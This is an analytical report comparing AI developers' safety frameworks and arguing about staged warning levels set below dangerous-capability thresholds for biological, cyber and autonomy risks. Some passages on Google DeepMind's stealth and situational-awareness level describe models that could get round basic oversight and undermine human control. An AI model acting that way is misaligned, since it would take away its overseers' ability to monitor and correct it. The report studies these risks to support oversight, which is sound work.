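# Staged warnings before dangerous-capability thresholds in AI development

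## Why a single danger threshold leaves a gap

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do, or help a person do, that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Developers look for such capabilities with tests, usually called evaluations. These include sets of questions with known answers, practical tasks that the model has to carry out by itself, and uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Anthropic used all three when it checked its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model for biological risk, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

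Test results alone don't oblige a developer to act, so some developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out in advance what they will do if a model turns out to have a given capability. The first appeared in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and by December 2025 METR had counted twelve published frameworks. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company says it will add new protections. Eight include conditions for halting development.

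A mandatory threshold is a line at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards, delay or stop. For nearly all the thresholds discussed here, this requirement comes from the company's own policy, which the company can rewrite. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, describe their thresholds for catastrophic risk in it, and comply with it, but the company still chooses where to set those thresholds. The statute allows "multiple-tiered thresholds" but does not require them. In Europe, companies that sign the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act agree to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

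The AI Act also sets a threshold, but in computing power. It classes a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk and puts stricter duties on its provider, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They see computing power only as a first filter, because it is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. In principle they would rather set limits on risk itself, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base decisions on. Capability thresholds are the workable compromise, and most frameworks use them.

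### What a threshold is made of

A working threshold has four elements. OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity is a useful example because The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* quotes its wording and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the procedure around it.

- What the developer measures: how far the model can help to build tools and run operations for cyberattack and cyberdefence.
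- The level that counts: the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It might do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.
- Who confirms the finding: the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reviews a report on the model's capabilities and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides.
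- The action that follows: tighter security, safeguards against misuse before any outside release, and safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself before large-scale use inside the company.

The action is fairly concrete, but the level isn't, because no test gives "reasonably hardened" as a result. Someone has to judge what scores on practice exercises imply about real attacks. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, lists as an open question how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

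It therefore matters who does the confirming. At OpenAI, insiders do it. At Google DeepMind, an "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, broadly welcomed the company's latest revision but criticised its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

All four elements cover what happens once someone has established that the model has crossed the danger threshold, but not what anyone should do beforehand.

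### Time to prepare, and something to do in the meantime

Safeguards take time to build. In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) acknowledged that many of the measures needed at its upper levels, such as hardened security, "require adequate lead time to implement". If a developer has a single threshold and no earlier warning, it starts building safeguards only after a test shows that a model has crossed the threshold. Because tests come at intervals, this can be some time after the crossing. For example, if tests run every three months and safeguards take six months to build, a model could spend up to nine months above the threshold without them.

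How much the missing lead time matters depends on where the harm would come from. If only public release could cause harm, the developer can withhold the model until the safeguards are ready. The delay costs money but does not reduce safety. This is a fair defence of a single threshold, and it probably applies in many cases.

A threshold that requires safeguards only before release doesn't cover harms that can arise while the model is still inside the company. A thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can remove any safeguards the developer trained into it. A model that the developer's own staff use for research could also do damage inside the company. For this reason, OpenAI's highest level, "Critical", calls for safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. In the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also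 promised to have hardened its security "by the time we hit" High. A developer can't reliably keep such a promise without advance warning that a model is approaching that level.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), if a model reached an early-warning threshold before the right protections were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or add other measures such as more precise tests. A developer without lead time can therefore still pause, but pausing is expensive, which gives the developer a reason to conclude that the model has not reached the danger threshold.

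Staged warnings are also needed when the tests are finished and nobody can tell which side of the threshold the model falls on. This is not rare, because evaluators may not have drawn out the model's best performance, and the test may only loosely represent the real task. METR quotes OpenAI's assessment that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. With only one threshold, a result like this has to be classified as either above or below it.

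Either result of a single-threshold test can cause problems. If a model falls below the threshold, developers treat it as safe. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for instance, a model that reaches none of the company's levels counts as posing acceptable risk for further development and deployment. If a model reaches the threshold, developers apply the full set of safeguards, which it may not need. Lowering the threshold would give developers more time, but they would also apply full safeguards to more models that don't need them.

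When it is unclear whether a model has reached a single danger threshold, the developer has no limited set of duties to follow, such as running better tests, restricting access and beginning security work. Developers can improvise these steps, but the Frontier Model Forum argues for setting thresholds in advance because decisions otherwise become ad hoc. That argument applies at least as strongly just below the threshold, where the evidence is weakest and a launch date may be close.

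Other industries use more than one threshold. Koessler and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in ten thousand and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Risks in the hundredfold range between those thresholds are neither. The comparison is limited because AI developers, unlike nuclear engineers, mostly can't estimate such probabilities. If anything, that suggests a wider range of uncertainty for AI.

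### Three things that go by the name of early warning

"Early warning" can now mean a signal that a model is near a danger threshold, a lower threshold with its own duties, or a public statement that the developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed one. These warnings require quite different amounts of action from a developer, and they fail in different ways.

Google DeepMind's mandatory thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. An alert threshold sits slightly below a CCL and flags that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. The distance between the two is the safety buffer. When a model sets off the alert, experts assess how close it is to the CCL and the company draws up a response plan, which usually centres on safeguards. But if Google DeepMind judges that the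 risk is acceptable and the CCL still distant, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. That is sensible if the threshold was set too low to begin with, but less reassuring if capabilities have arrived sooner than expected.

A Tracked Capability Level (TCL) is a level below a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Google DeepMind defines it by the harm a model could do, not by its distance from a CCL. Without safeguards, a model at a TCL may pose a heightened risk of *significant* but not severe harm. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025; updated April 2026), the post that announced the change, gives the purpose as spotting "less extreme risks sooner". A model at a TCL needs safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk, but not the formal safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) that a CCL requires. So far the company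 has set one TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for stealth and situational awareness (a model's ability to understand its surroundings and get round basic oversight), but none for cyberattack.

A model could reach a TCL and stay well short of the corresponding CCL for years, so reaching a TCL can be a warning that something worse is close, but it isn't always one. It does bring duties into force earlier. The stealth level comes closest to providing a way to act under uncertainty, because it applies when Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that a model without further safeguards would significantly undermine human control.

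OpenAI used the same phrase in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the company's caveat that this was a preliminary assessment and not a classification. The classification followed on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Saying that a level cannot be ruled out means that the model may already have reached it. In a precautionary designation, the developer goes further and treats the model as having reached the threshold because it cannot show otherwise.

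These statements differ in what would make them wrong. An alert is a false alarm if the CCL was not near. A TCL finding can be correct even if no model ever reaches the CCL, since it claims only the lesser capability. A statement that the developer "cannot rule out" the CCL is very hard to prove wrong, because the developer may have been right to be unsure even if the model later turns out to fall short. Such statements are therefore a poor basis for judging how good a developer's warnings are.

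### How the levels changed, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's original framework, dated 18 December 2023, covered four categories of risk (cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy), each with four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical). In cybersecurity, Medium meant roughly that the model more than doubled a skilled attacker's productivity on key tasks. High meant that it could develop valuable exploits against hardened targets without human help, and Critical extended this to all software. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored Medium or below with its safeguards in place, and would develop it further only at High or below. OpenAI said it used these gradations to "get in front of escalating threats".

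The Medium level, then, mostly set out what was allowed. The closest thing to a warning stage was the bracketed phrase "(or are forecasted to reach)", which meant that OpenAI had to harden security if it reached High or was forecast to. Possible measures included immediately restricting access to a list of named people. The testing team also had to forecast changes in risk and summarise the evidence for an "early warning" or "heads up" as needed, alongside a monthly report to the company's leadership and board. None of these provisions specified how much evidence a forecast needed to count.

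Google DeepMind's first framework, published on 17 May 2024, introduced "early warning evaluations" with a specific pass condition. Meeting that condition would flag that a model might reach a critical capability level (CCL) before the next round of tests. The company aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method, and after every three months of fine-tuning. The framework tied the warning level to this testing interval so that the buffer between the warning level and the CCL could cover the gap between rounds.

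On 15 April 2025, OpenAI cut its four levels to two, High and Critical, each with specific commitments. OpenAI called this streamlining, which is mostly fair given how little Medium had required. The forecast clause may have been a greater loss than the Medium level. It does not appear in the announcement, which describes safeguards for systems that "reach" a level.

Google DeepMind instead added lower levels, the TCLs, in version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026, after revisions in February and September 2025. This addition and the other company's removal of its lower levels both happened within a little over two years.

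In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Late that year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a series of capability thresholds for the whole industry. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before advancing past each threshold, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They would therefore need to know in advance that they were approaching each one.

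## Deciding whether a lower warning stage is needed, and which kind

A warning stage requires a developer to run extra tests and make one more decision that it can get wrong, so it needs a definite purpose. One purpose is to gain time to prepare. Another relates to limits on the evidence a developer can gather. Biological weapons are the clearest example, because nobody can ethically run the test that would show conclusively whether a model could help someone build one.

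### Why final thresholds lean towards "not crossed"

Thresholds for biological risk usually describe an end result. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches High if it gives people with only a basic technical background enough help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to create known biological or chemical threats. One way a model can reach Critical is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

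To check either of these, a developer tests parts of the work of making a weapon, because it can't ask volunteers to make one. OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release). It tests whether a model can supply the sensitive information each stage needs, such as how to troubleshoot a laboratory process.

Evaluators need evidence about nearly the whole chain of work to find that a model has crossed the threshold, but they can find that it hasn't if the model failed, or the evidence is unclear, at just one stage. There is nearly always such a stage, so assessments against a threshold at the end of the chain lean towards "not crossed", even when everyone involved is honest.

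Suppose evaluators are 85% confident, for each of the five stages separately, that the model gives an attacker enough help. If their doubts about the stages are independent, they would be only about 44% confident (0.85 to the fifth power) that it helps enough at all five. They can then report that the model has probably not reached the threshold, even though every test on its own points towards danger.

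This lean is partly justified. If an attack really needs all five stages, an attacker whose model is useless at one of them gets stuck there, and 44% is the right answer. But the doubts about each stage are probably not independent, because a model that can troubleshoot one laboratory process can probably troubleshoot the next. That pulls the combined figure back up towards 85%.

Evaluators make a mistake when they treat a stage they haven't tested properly as one the model failed. OpenAI regards the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, so a failed test is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than a passed test is that it has one. It is also a mistake to respond to a 44% chance of a catastrophic capability exactly as one would to a 1% chance, and a threshold with only two possible findings makes developers do that.

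With intermediate levels, partial evidence would be enough to start the warning stage, and anyone who wanted to hold off would have to explain why. A developer could tie a level to something it can measure, such as how long novices take to finish a laboratory task with the model's help, or how often an expert has to correct the model. It could also set separate levels for knowledge and for practical execution. Choosing the numbers beforehand would make it harder for the developer to dismiss an unwelcome result.

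Without such levels, protection in the doubtful range depends on the developer's goodwill. In June 2026 Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the one for novel weapons. It added protections against both kinds of weapons, although the CB-2 finding didn't require the second set and a similar finding wouldn't require it next time. A defender of single thresholds could still fairly call this a success, since Anthropic did add the protections.

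### Reversing the burden without adding a level

A developer could correct the lean with only one threshold. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leaders, requires a company to put protections in place if a model has a hazardous capability or if the company can't produce reasonably strong evidence that the model lacks it. If the company can't add the protections in time, it must halt.

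Evaluators can still clear a model under this rule if it can't complete one necessary stage, but they have to prove that it can't, and an untested stage no longer counts in the model's favour. They look for a task that the dangerous capability would require, then show that the model can't do it even after a serious effort of the kind a malicious actor with the model's weights might make. That effort includes training the model further for harmful tasks and connecting it to whatever tools help most.

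The drawback is that the developer spends resources on full safeguards for models that turn out to be harmless. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. With overhead that high, a developer will want to be fairly sure such measures are needed before extending them to every model in doubt, so a less demanding first stage is useful.

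The case for a first stage is weaker where the safeguards already exist. OpenAI expects to reuse many of them from one release to the next, so most releases will need few new ones. A developer that already protects all its main models to the High standard gains little from a warning that the next one is nearing High, and far more from a warning about Critical, the level above. When OpenAI published its 2025 framework, it had not specified any safeguards for Critical, and its rule for that level was to halt development until it had specified them.

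### Objections to adding a level

Each added level requires another judgement from the developer, which could decide in its own favour, especially if the level is vaguely defined. For example, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, one of the company's newer levels, the TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, differs from the CCL only in applying to "significant" instead of "severe" harm, and the company doesn't explain how to distinguish the two in practice.

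A single threshold also leaves the developer discretion, though, because the developer decides how much to do, if anything, below it. A test score leaves less discretion than a description of harm. Under METR's template, a developer publishes benchmark scores below which it is confident that a model has not reached the hazardous level, along with its best estimate of what a model at that level would score. Outsiders can see the range of uncertainty between the two figures. The developer still uses judgement to choose the benchmarks and figures, but it does so before the results come in. The objection is therefore a good one against levels defined only in words, but much weaker against levels defined by numbers.

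A developer might also ignore a lower warning level, or move it once a model reaches it. Google DeepMind's framework already allows the company to update an alert threshold after a model reaches it. The company may also correct in the other direction, by testing more often or adjusting its alert thresholds, if progress is so fast that the safety buffer no longer suffices. The framework doesn't require it to publish the old and new values in either case. Under METR's stricter template, a committee has to approve any change to the policy at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the developer records changes to its early-warning scores and justifies them publicly.

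Developers also revise upper thresholds, so the possibility of revision is not an argument against lower levels in particular. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi repeats the critic Nathan Calvin's charge that version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk.

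Changes to warning levels may attract less attention, however. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that version 3.1, which introduced the company's TCLs, was the only version to appear without a press release. Flynn and colleagues added a short note to their post from the previous September. A public record of changes probably matters more for a warning level than for the threshold above it, because fewer people are watching the warning level.

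A third difficulty is that a model much better than the last one can pass both the warning level and the mandatory threshold between two rounds of tests, which leaves the developer no lead time. Wider buffers and more frequent tests make this less likely but do not rule it out.

Forecasts can help because developers can make them before the model is finished and tested. A developer that follows METR's template writes a safety case before scaling up a leading model, arguing that the next round of training won't pass any hazardous threshold for which the developer lacks protections. The evidence includes scaling laws, which are fitted relationships between the computing power used in training and a model's performance. A third party has to approve the case before training goes ahead.

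OpenAI's 2025 framework also retains a forecast clause, which requires additional safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical. The framework's announcement mentioned only systems that reach a capability level, so OpenAI gave up less in 2025 than the announcement suggests. Like the 2023 version, the framework doesn't specify how confident a forecast has to be.

If a model jumps past both the warning stage and the dangerous-capability threshold, the developer is roughly where it would have been with a single threshold. It could be worse off if it delayed work on safeguards because it expected a warning first. A developer that adopts a warning stage should not treat the absence of a warning as proof that it has time.

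The last objection is that outsiders can hold a company to a simple scheme more easily than to a complicated one. OpenAI's experience lends this some support. When it dropped its Low and Medium levels in 2025, it said they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work", and it described the two remaining levels as "clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments".

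The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* makes the same case more bluntly, saying that every model was at least Low, everyone agreed that a Medium model was fine to release, and by 2025 any decent model was Medium anyway. It still regrets the loss of the four levels, because they gave people a scale for thinking about how dangerous a model was. That is a reasonable argument for a rating scale but a poor one for a warning stage, which is meant to prompt action.

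OpenAI's explanation is a reason not to have levels that carry no duties. OpenAI could have addressed the same complaint by giving Medium a duty, such as more frequent tests or an early start on security work. Cutting the number of levels also didn't make the company easy to hold to account. Another critical commentary on the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judges that the document isn't much of a commitment and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

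A lower warning level can meet most of these objections if it is a published number and reaching it triggers a duty. None of the three large companies' frameworks quite provides such a level.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind uses two lower warning stages side by side. In version 3.1 of its framework, the alert threshold concerns how close a model is to a critical capability level (CCL).

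1. Before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, Google DeepMind assesses the model's dangerous capabilities in full.
2. When a later version finishes post-training (the refinement that follows the main training run), staff compare it with the version they last assessed. They look at features such as its size and its scores on general benchmarks. If the gain could undermine the earlier argument that the risk is acceptable, they repeat the full assessment.
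3. The assessment centres on early-warning evaluations, which test the model in specific threat scenarios. Evaluators add tools and extra computing power to imitate the systems that people are likely to build around the model.
4. The company checks for signs that the model has reached the alert threshold, which can draw on expert opinion as well as test results. If it has, work on the response plan begins.

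The second step reduces testing, because most new versions get only a light check. It could also miss a dangerous ability that doesn't show up in general benchmarks, although the company may run shortened versions of the danger tests to confirm that a model is still below its levels.

The one exemption lets Google DeepMind give a model to a small group of trusted testers without a full assessment, provided that its internal governance function would accept the remaining risk even if the model had already reached a TCL or CCL. This is sensible because access is limited enough that not knowing whether the model has reached either level matters less.

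The framework gives no values for the alert thresholds and describes them only as "marginally earlier" than the CCLs. It also sets no deadline for the response plan. An outsider can learn from it that a warning stage exists and roughly what follows, but not how early the warning comes.

### The two Tracked Capability Levels

The TCLs are capability levels in their own right. Under Google DeepMind's definition, a model reaches the CBRN TCL if the uplift it gives to people or groups with modest resources, judged against a set of reference scenarios, creates a "material risk" of attacks whose harm could be significant without being severe. Uplift means help that lets these actors achieve more than they could without generative AI. The CBRN CCL concerns the same actors and scenarios, but the outcome is additional expected harm "at severe scale".

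The CBRN TCL therefore has the same evidence problem as the CCL. To find that a model has reached the TCL, evaluators still have to believe that a whole attack, though a smaller one, is feasible, and someone can still argue that it hasn't by pointing to one missing stage. The TCL makes duties apply earlier, but it doesn't shift the burden of proof as a level for a single bottleneck would.

The other TCL concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when its "instrumental reasoning abilities" (its capacity to work out means to an end) give it enough of both that, "absent additional mitigations, we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Stealth is the "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms", and situational awareness is the "ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting".

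That last phrase shifts the burden of proof, because evaluators have to rule something out before they can place a model below the level. But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the definition "notably vague" and says it isn't clear which evaluations the company would use to apply it. This matters because the strictness of a requirement to rule out a danger depends on which tests developers accept as ruling it out.

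The company's duties differ somewhat between the two TCLs. For a model at the CBRN level, the company develops safeguards, tests them and assesses the remaining risk before it releases the model externally. These steps aren't required for internal use or further development. For a model at the stealth level, the company carries out periodic assessments that also cover high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research or building the company's own security systems. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

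At a CCL, Google DeepMind adds the safety case and a recommended security level for the model's weights, taken from the research organisation RAND's scale. For the misuse CCLs this is "Security Level 2+", RAND's second level plus extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It rises to level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and to level 4 for one that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams.

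TCLs have no recommended security level. Google DeepMind only has to judge that its security is adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models. It may make the same judgement at a CCL instead of meeting the recommended level, so TCLs and CCLs differ less on security than they appear to. The safety case is a firmer distinction between them.

Google DeepMind is also allowed to consider what other publicly available models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which could weaken the CBRN TCL in practice. If a rival's model is equally capable and less well protected, the company can conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. The same allowance applies at the misuse CCLs, but the company is likely to use it more often at the TCL, because more models will have reached that lower level.

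### OpenAI's two levels and the steps before them

OpenAI's 2025 framework has no lower level, but its procedure includes something close to a warning stage. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests, called Scalable Evaluations, on every model the framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.

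The group can then conclude whether the model has crossed the capability threshold. If the tests that take fewer resources don't provide enough evidence, the group can recommend what OpenAI calls a deep dive, which takes more resources. This may involve laboratory studies, tests by outside organisations, or experts who try to get harmful help from the model.

Two more provisions apply before any formal finding. If a system "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", OpenAI starts work on the safeguards for that threshold. The forecast clause for Critical goes further and requires additional safeguards during development. Neither provision depends on an indicative threshold, and the framework doesn't publish the indicative scores. OpenAI has the parts of a warning stage, but an outsider can't tell when it has begun.

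The High level for AI self-improvement is an exception, because it serves as an early warning for Critical. A model reaches it when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI requires stronger security controls at this level but, unlike at the High levels for biology and cybersecurity, doesn't list safeguards against misuse. It calls the level an "earlier milestone" by which it needs to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that Critical will require. A mandatory threshold can also serve as a warning level if its duties include preparing for the next threshold.

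Precautionary designation covers part of the gap between High and Critical. Astra spent 25 days in that gap, from the "cannot rule out" statement in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) to OpenAI's formal finding. The 2025 framework has no separate procedure for such a period. It requires a halt for a Critical model until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, but it doesn't settle whether "cannot rule out" is enough to trigger the halt. A strict reader could argue that a model in this position counts as "forecasted to reach" Critical and needs the extra safeguards, while a lenient reader could argue that nothing applies until the formal finding.

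OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or their designee, makes the final decisions on all this. Leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can act without waiting for it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices meet legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The company said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but the September finding on Astra still relied on it.

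In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a different way of staging. A model moves from research in isolated environments to practical use by employees and then to outside users, with a safety review required before each move. The stages depend on who can use the model, not on how capable it is. Each review checks whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This reduces the damage from a wrong finding, because a model the company has misjudged still has to pass another review before it reaches more people. The staging doesn't by itself show that a capability threshold is close.

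At the end of that month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed industry-wide thresholds, the first of which would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to the news site Anews. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as one of the common yardsticks. Such a warning would be based on a gap between a model's ability and its developer's oversight, whereas the frameworks discussed above focus mainly on particular dangerous skills.

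### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

Anthropic has two mandatory thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, which cover different harms. CB-1 exists because help with known weapons is dangerous in itself. A model that reaches it is part of the way to CB-2, but the company learns little from this about how near CB-2 is.

In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic is unusually open in acknowledging that its tests may not clearly separate safe models from dangerous ones, and that developers may spend a long time in a "zone of ambiguity". A warning stage should solve this problem, but the policy doesn't make the zone a stage, because no particular result marks its start and no fixed set of duties applies inside it.

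In practice, Anthropic has taken precautions case by case. In 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, a higher tier of safeguards, as a precaution while it was still unsure whether the model required them. That decision relied on the company's willingness to accept the burden of the extra safeguards.

Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports, in which it assesses risk by degree. In the August 2026 report, for example, it claims that severe, pervasive misalignment of a kind it doesn't know about is "very unlikely" in its models, and that catastrophic harm from one class of internal misuse by a model is "likely to be mitigated". Graded claims carry more information than a finding of "crossed" or "not crossed", so they suit the doubtful range better. But a change from "very unlikely" to "somewhat unlikely" doesn't require the company to do anything unless someone has specified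 a response.

External review may compensate for some of this. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* contrasts Google DeepMind's promise to involve outsiders "as needed" with Anthropic's commitment to seek external review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions. Reviewers can challenge a claim that a model is still below CB-2, but they have no published warning level to check it against. Anthropic has also updated its threshold for novel weapons, so its earlier findings may be based on a different threshold from the one it applies now.

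### Zones, indicators and cheap screening tests

A July 2025 technical report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, defines the middle range explicitly by sorting models into green, yellow and red zones. The yellow line is an early-warning indicator, and the red line marks intolerable risk. Green permits routine deployment with continued monitoring, yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red means suspending development or deployment. This gives models in doubt their own zone and response, whereas the large American companies' frameworks mostly leave such cases to a committee.

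SaferAI, a French non-profit, has a framework that borrows from risk management in other industries. The developer pairs a key risk indicator, which is a measurable sign of danger such as a score on a cyberattack benchmark, with a key control indicator, which measures how well a safeguard works. When the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator must reach a set value too. A developer could add any number of steps by pairing higher risk scores with stronger controls. The scheme requires knowing how much protection a given score calls for, which is the hardest part to estimate.

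METR's template has the most explicit lower stage of all, partly because it addresses developers with fewer resources. Such a developer begins with cheap checks and regards its model as safe, as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, while three conditions hold:

- The model scores below a set of limits on general benchmarks, which shows that it is behind the leading models of a chosen date (early 2024 in METR's example).
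- It also scores below the "pre-hazard thresholds", which are limits on cheap tests of biology, cyberattack and AI research skills.
- The developer has not trained it specially on chemical or biological data.

If any of these fails, the fuller regime takes effect at once. The responsible employee or team notifies the chief executive, the outside auditor and the rest of the organisation. The developer then evaluates the model's dangerous capabilities in depth. It repeats the evaluation at least every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times more effective compute. A committee and a third-party organisation have the final say on which capabilities the developer can rule out. The developer halts frontier development if it can't confirm, within four weeks of starting the evaluation, that its security matches the model's capabilities.

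METR leaves the pre-hazard scores blank, but it gives reference results and advises setting the limits well below the scores of both human experts and the reference models. On BioLP-Bench, a test of understanding of biological laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 model 33% and its GPT-4o model 20%. Crossing the limit shows only that low-effort tests can no longer establish that a model is safe. This is much easier to prove than that the model is dangerous, and it is a good use of partial evidence.

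A screen that compares new models with the best models of early 2024 is useless to a leading developer in late 2026, because every new model would fail it and go straight to full testing. METR acknowledges that the later part of the template may not be adequate for companies with the most advanced models. Such companies could keep the structure but would need harder tests and new limits.

### Matching the stage to the problem

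A developer should first decide why it wants a warning. If safeguards for the next threshold will take months to build, the developer needs an alert threshold, because it can estimate how long it has only from how far the model is below the next threshold. If a model could already do significant harm well below that threshold, the developer needs a level like the TCL, with safeguards that apply whether or not the model is close to the next threshold.

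If testing is finished and it is still unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold, the developer can treat it as having crossed until evidence shows otherwise. This is the simplest option if the safeguards exist and are affordable. If they don't exist, or would cost too much to apply to every doubtful model, it is better to attach limited duties to measurable bottlenecks. A developer whose models are far behind the leaders may need only a cheap screening test to show when full testing should begin.

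A company can combine these designs, as Google DeepMind does, but each extra one is worth having only if it changes what the company does. A developer with ready-made safeguards and a reversed burden of proof at the upper threshold could reasonably decide against a separate lower level. The case for a lower level is much stronger at the highest thresholds, where nobody has finished the safeguards and a mistaken halt would be very expensive.

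| Design | What starts the lower stage | What it obliges | Who decides | Is the level published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: alert threshold | Test results, expert opinion or other evidence that a model may reach a CCL before the next full assessment | An analysis of how close the CCL is, and a response plan | The company, with outside experts as needed | No values in the framework |
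| Google DeepMind: TCL | A capability that could lead to significant but not severe harm, or that leaves loss of human control impossible to rule out | An assessment of the remaining risk, with safeguards where needed to make it acceptable | An internal governance function | Yes, in words only |
| OpenAI: steps before High or Critical | An indicative score, a judgement that a model is likely to cross, or a forecast of Critical | Work on safeguards when crossing looks likely, and safeguards during development if the forecast is Critical; deeper tests are optional | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and company leadership decides | High and Critical in words; no indicative scores in the framework |
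| Anthropic: zone of ambiguity | No defined result | No fixed duties | Anthropic, with external review of some Risk Reports | No separate lower level |
| METR: pre-hazard thresholds | A score at or above the limit on any of the cheap tests | Full evaluation, notice to the chief executive, auditor and staff, and protections or a halt if the developer can't rule out a hazard | A committee and a third-party organisation | Yes, once the developer has filled in the scores |

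## Choosing what to measure

A warning can come early only if the developer measures something that changes before the dangerous capability is complete. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks "precursors", which are earlier skills that lead to a hazardous capability. In cybersecurity, for example, finding a flaw in one program is a step toward taking over a company's whole network. A useful precursor improves well before the dangerous capability appears, is cheap enough to measure often, and still leaves the best models room to improve. Benchmarks, long tasks with partial credit, uplift trials and expert judgement each meet only some of these conditions.

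### What each kind of evidence costs and how early it moves

Automated benchmarks are sets of tasks that a computer can mark. In cybersecurity, the usual tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a small target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". METR uses a larger benchmark of software tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the roughly 1,000 runs needed for an estimate should take about a day, but with repairs and checks for cheating, the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

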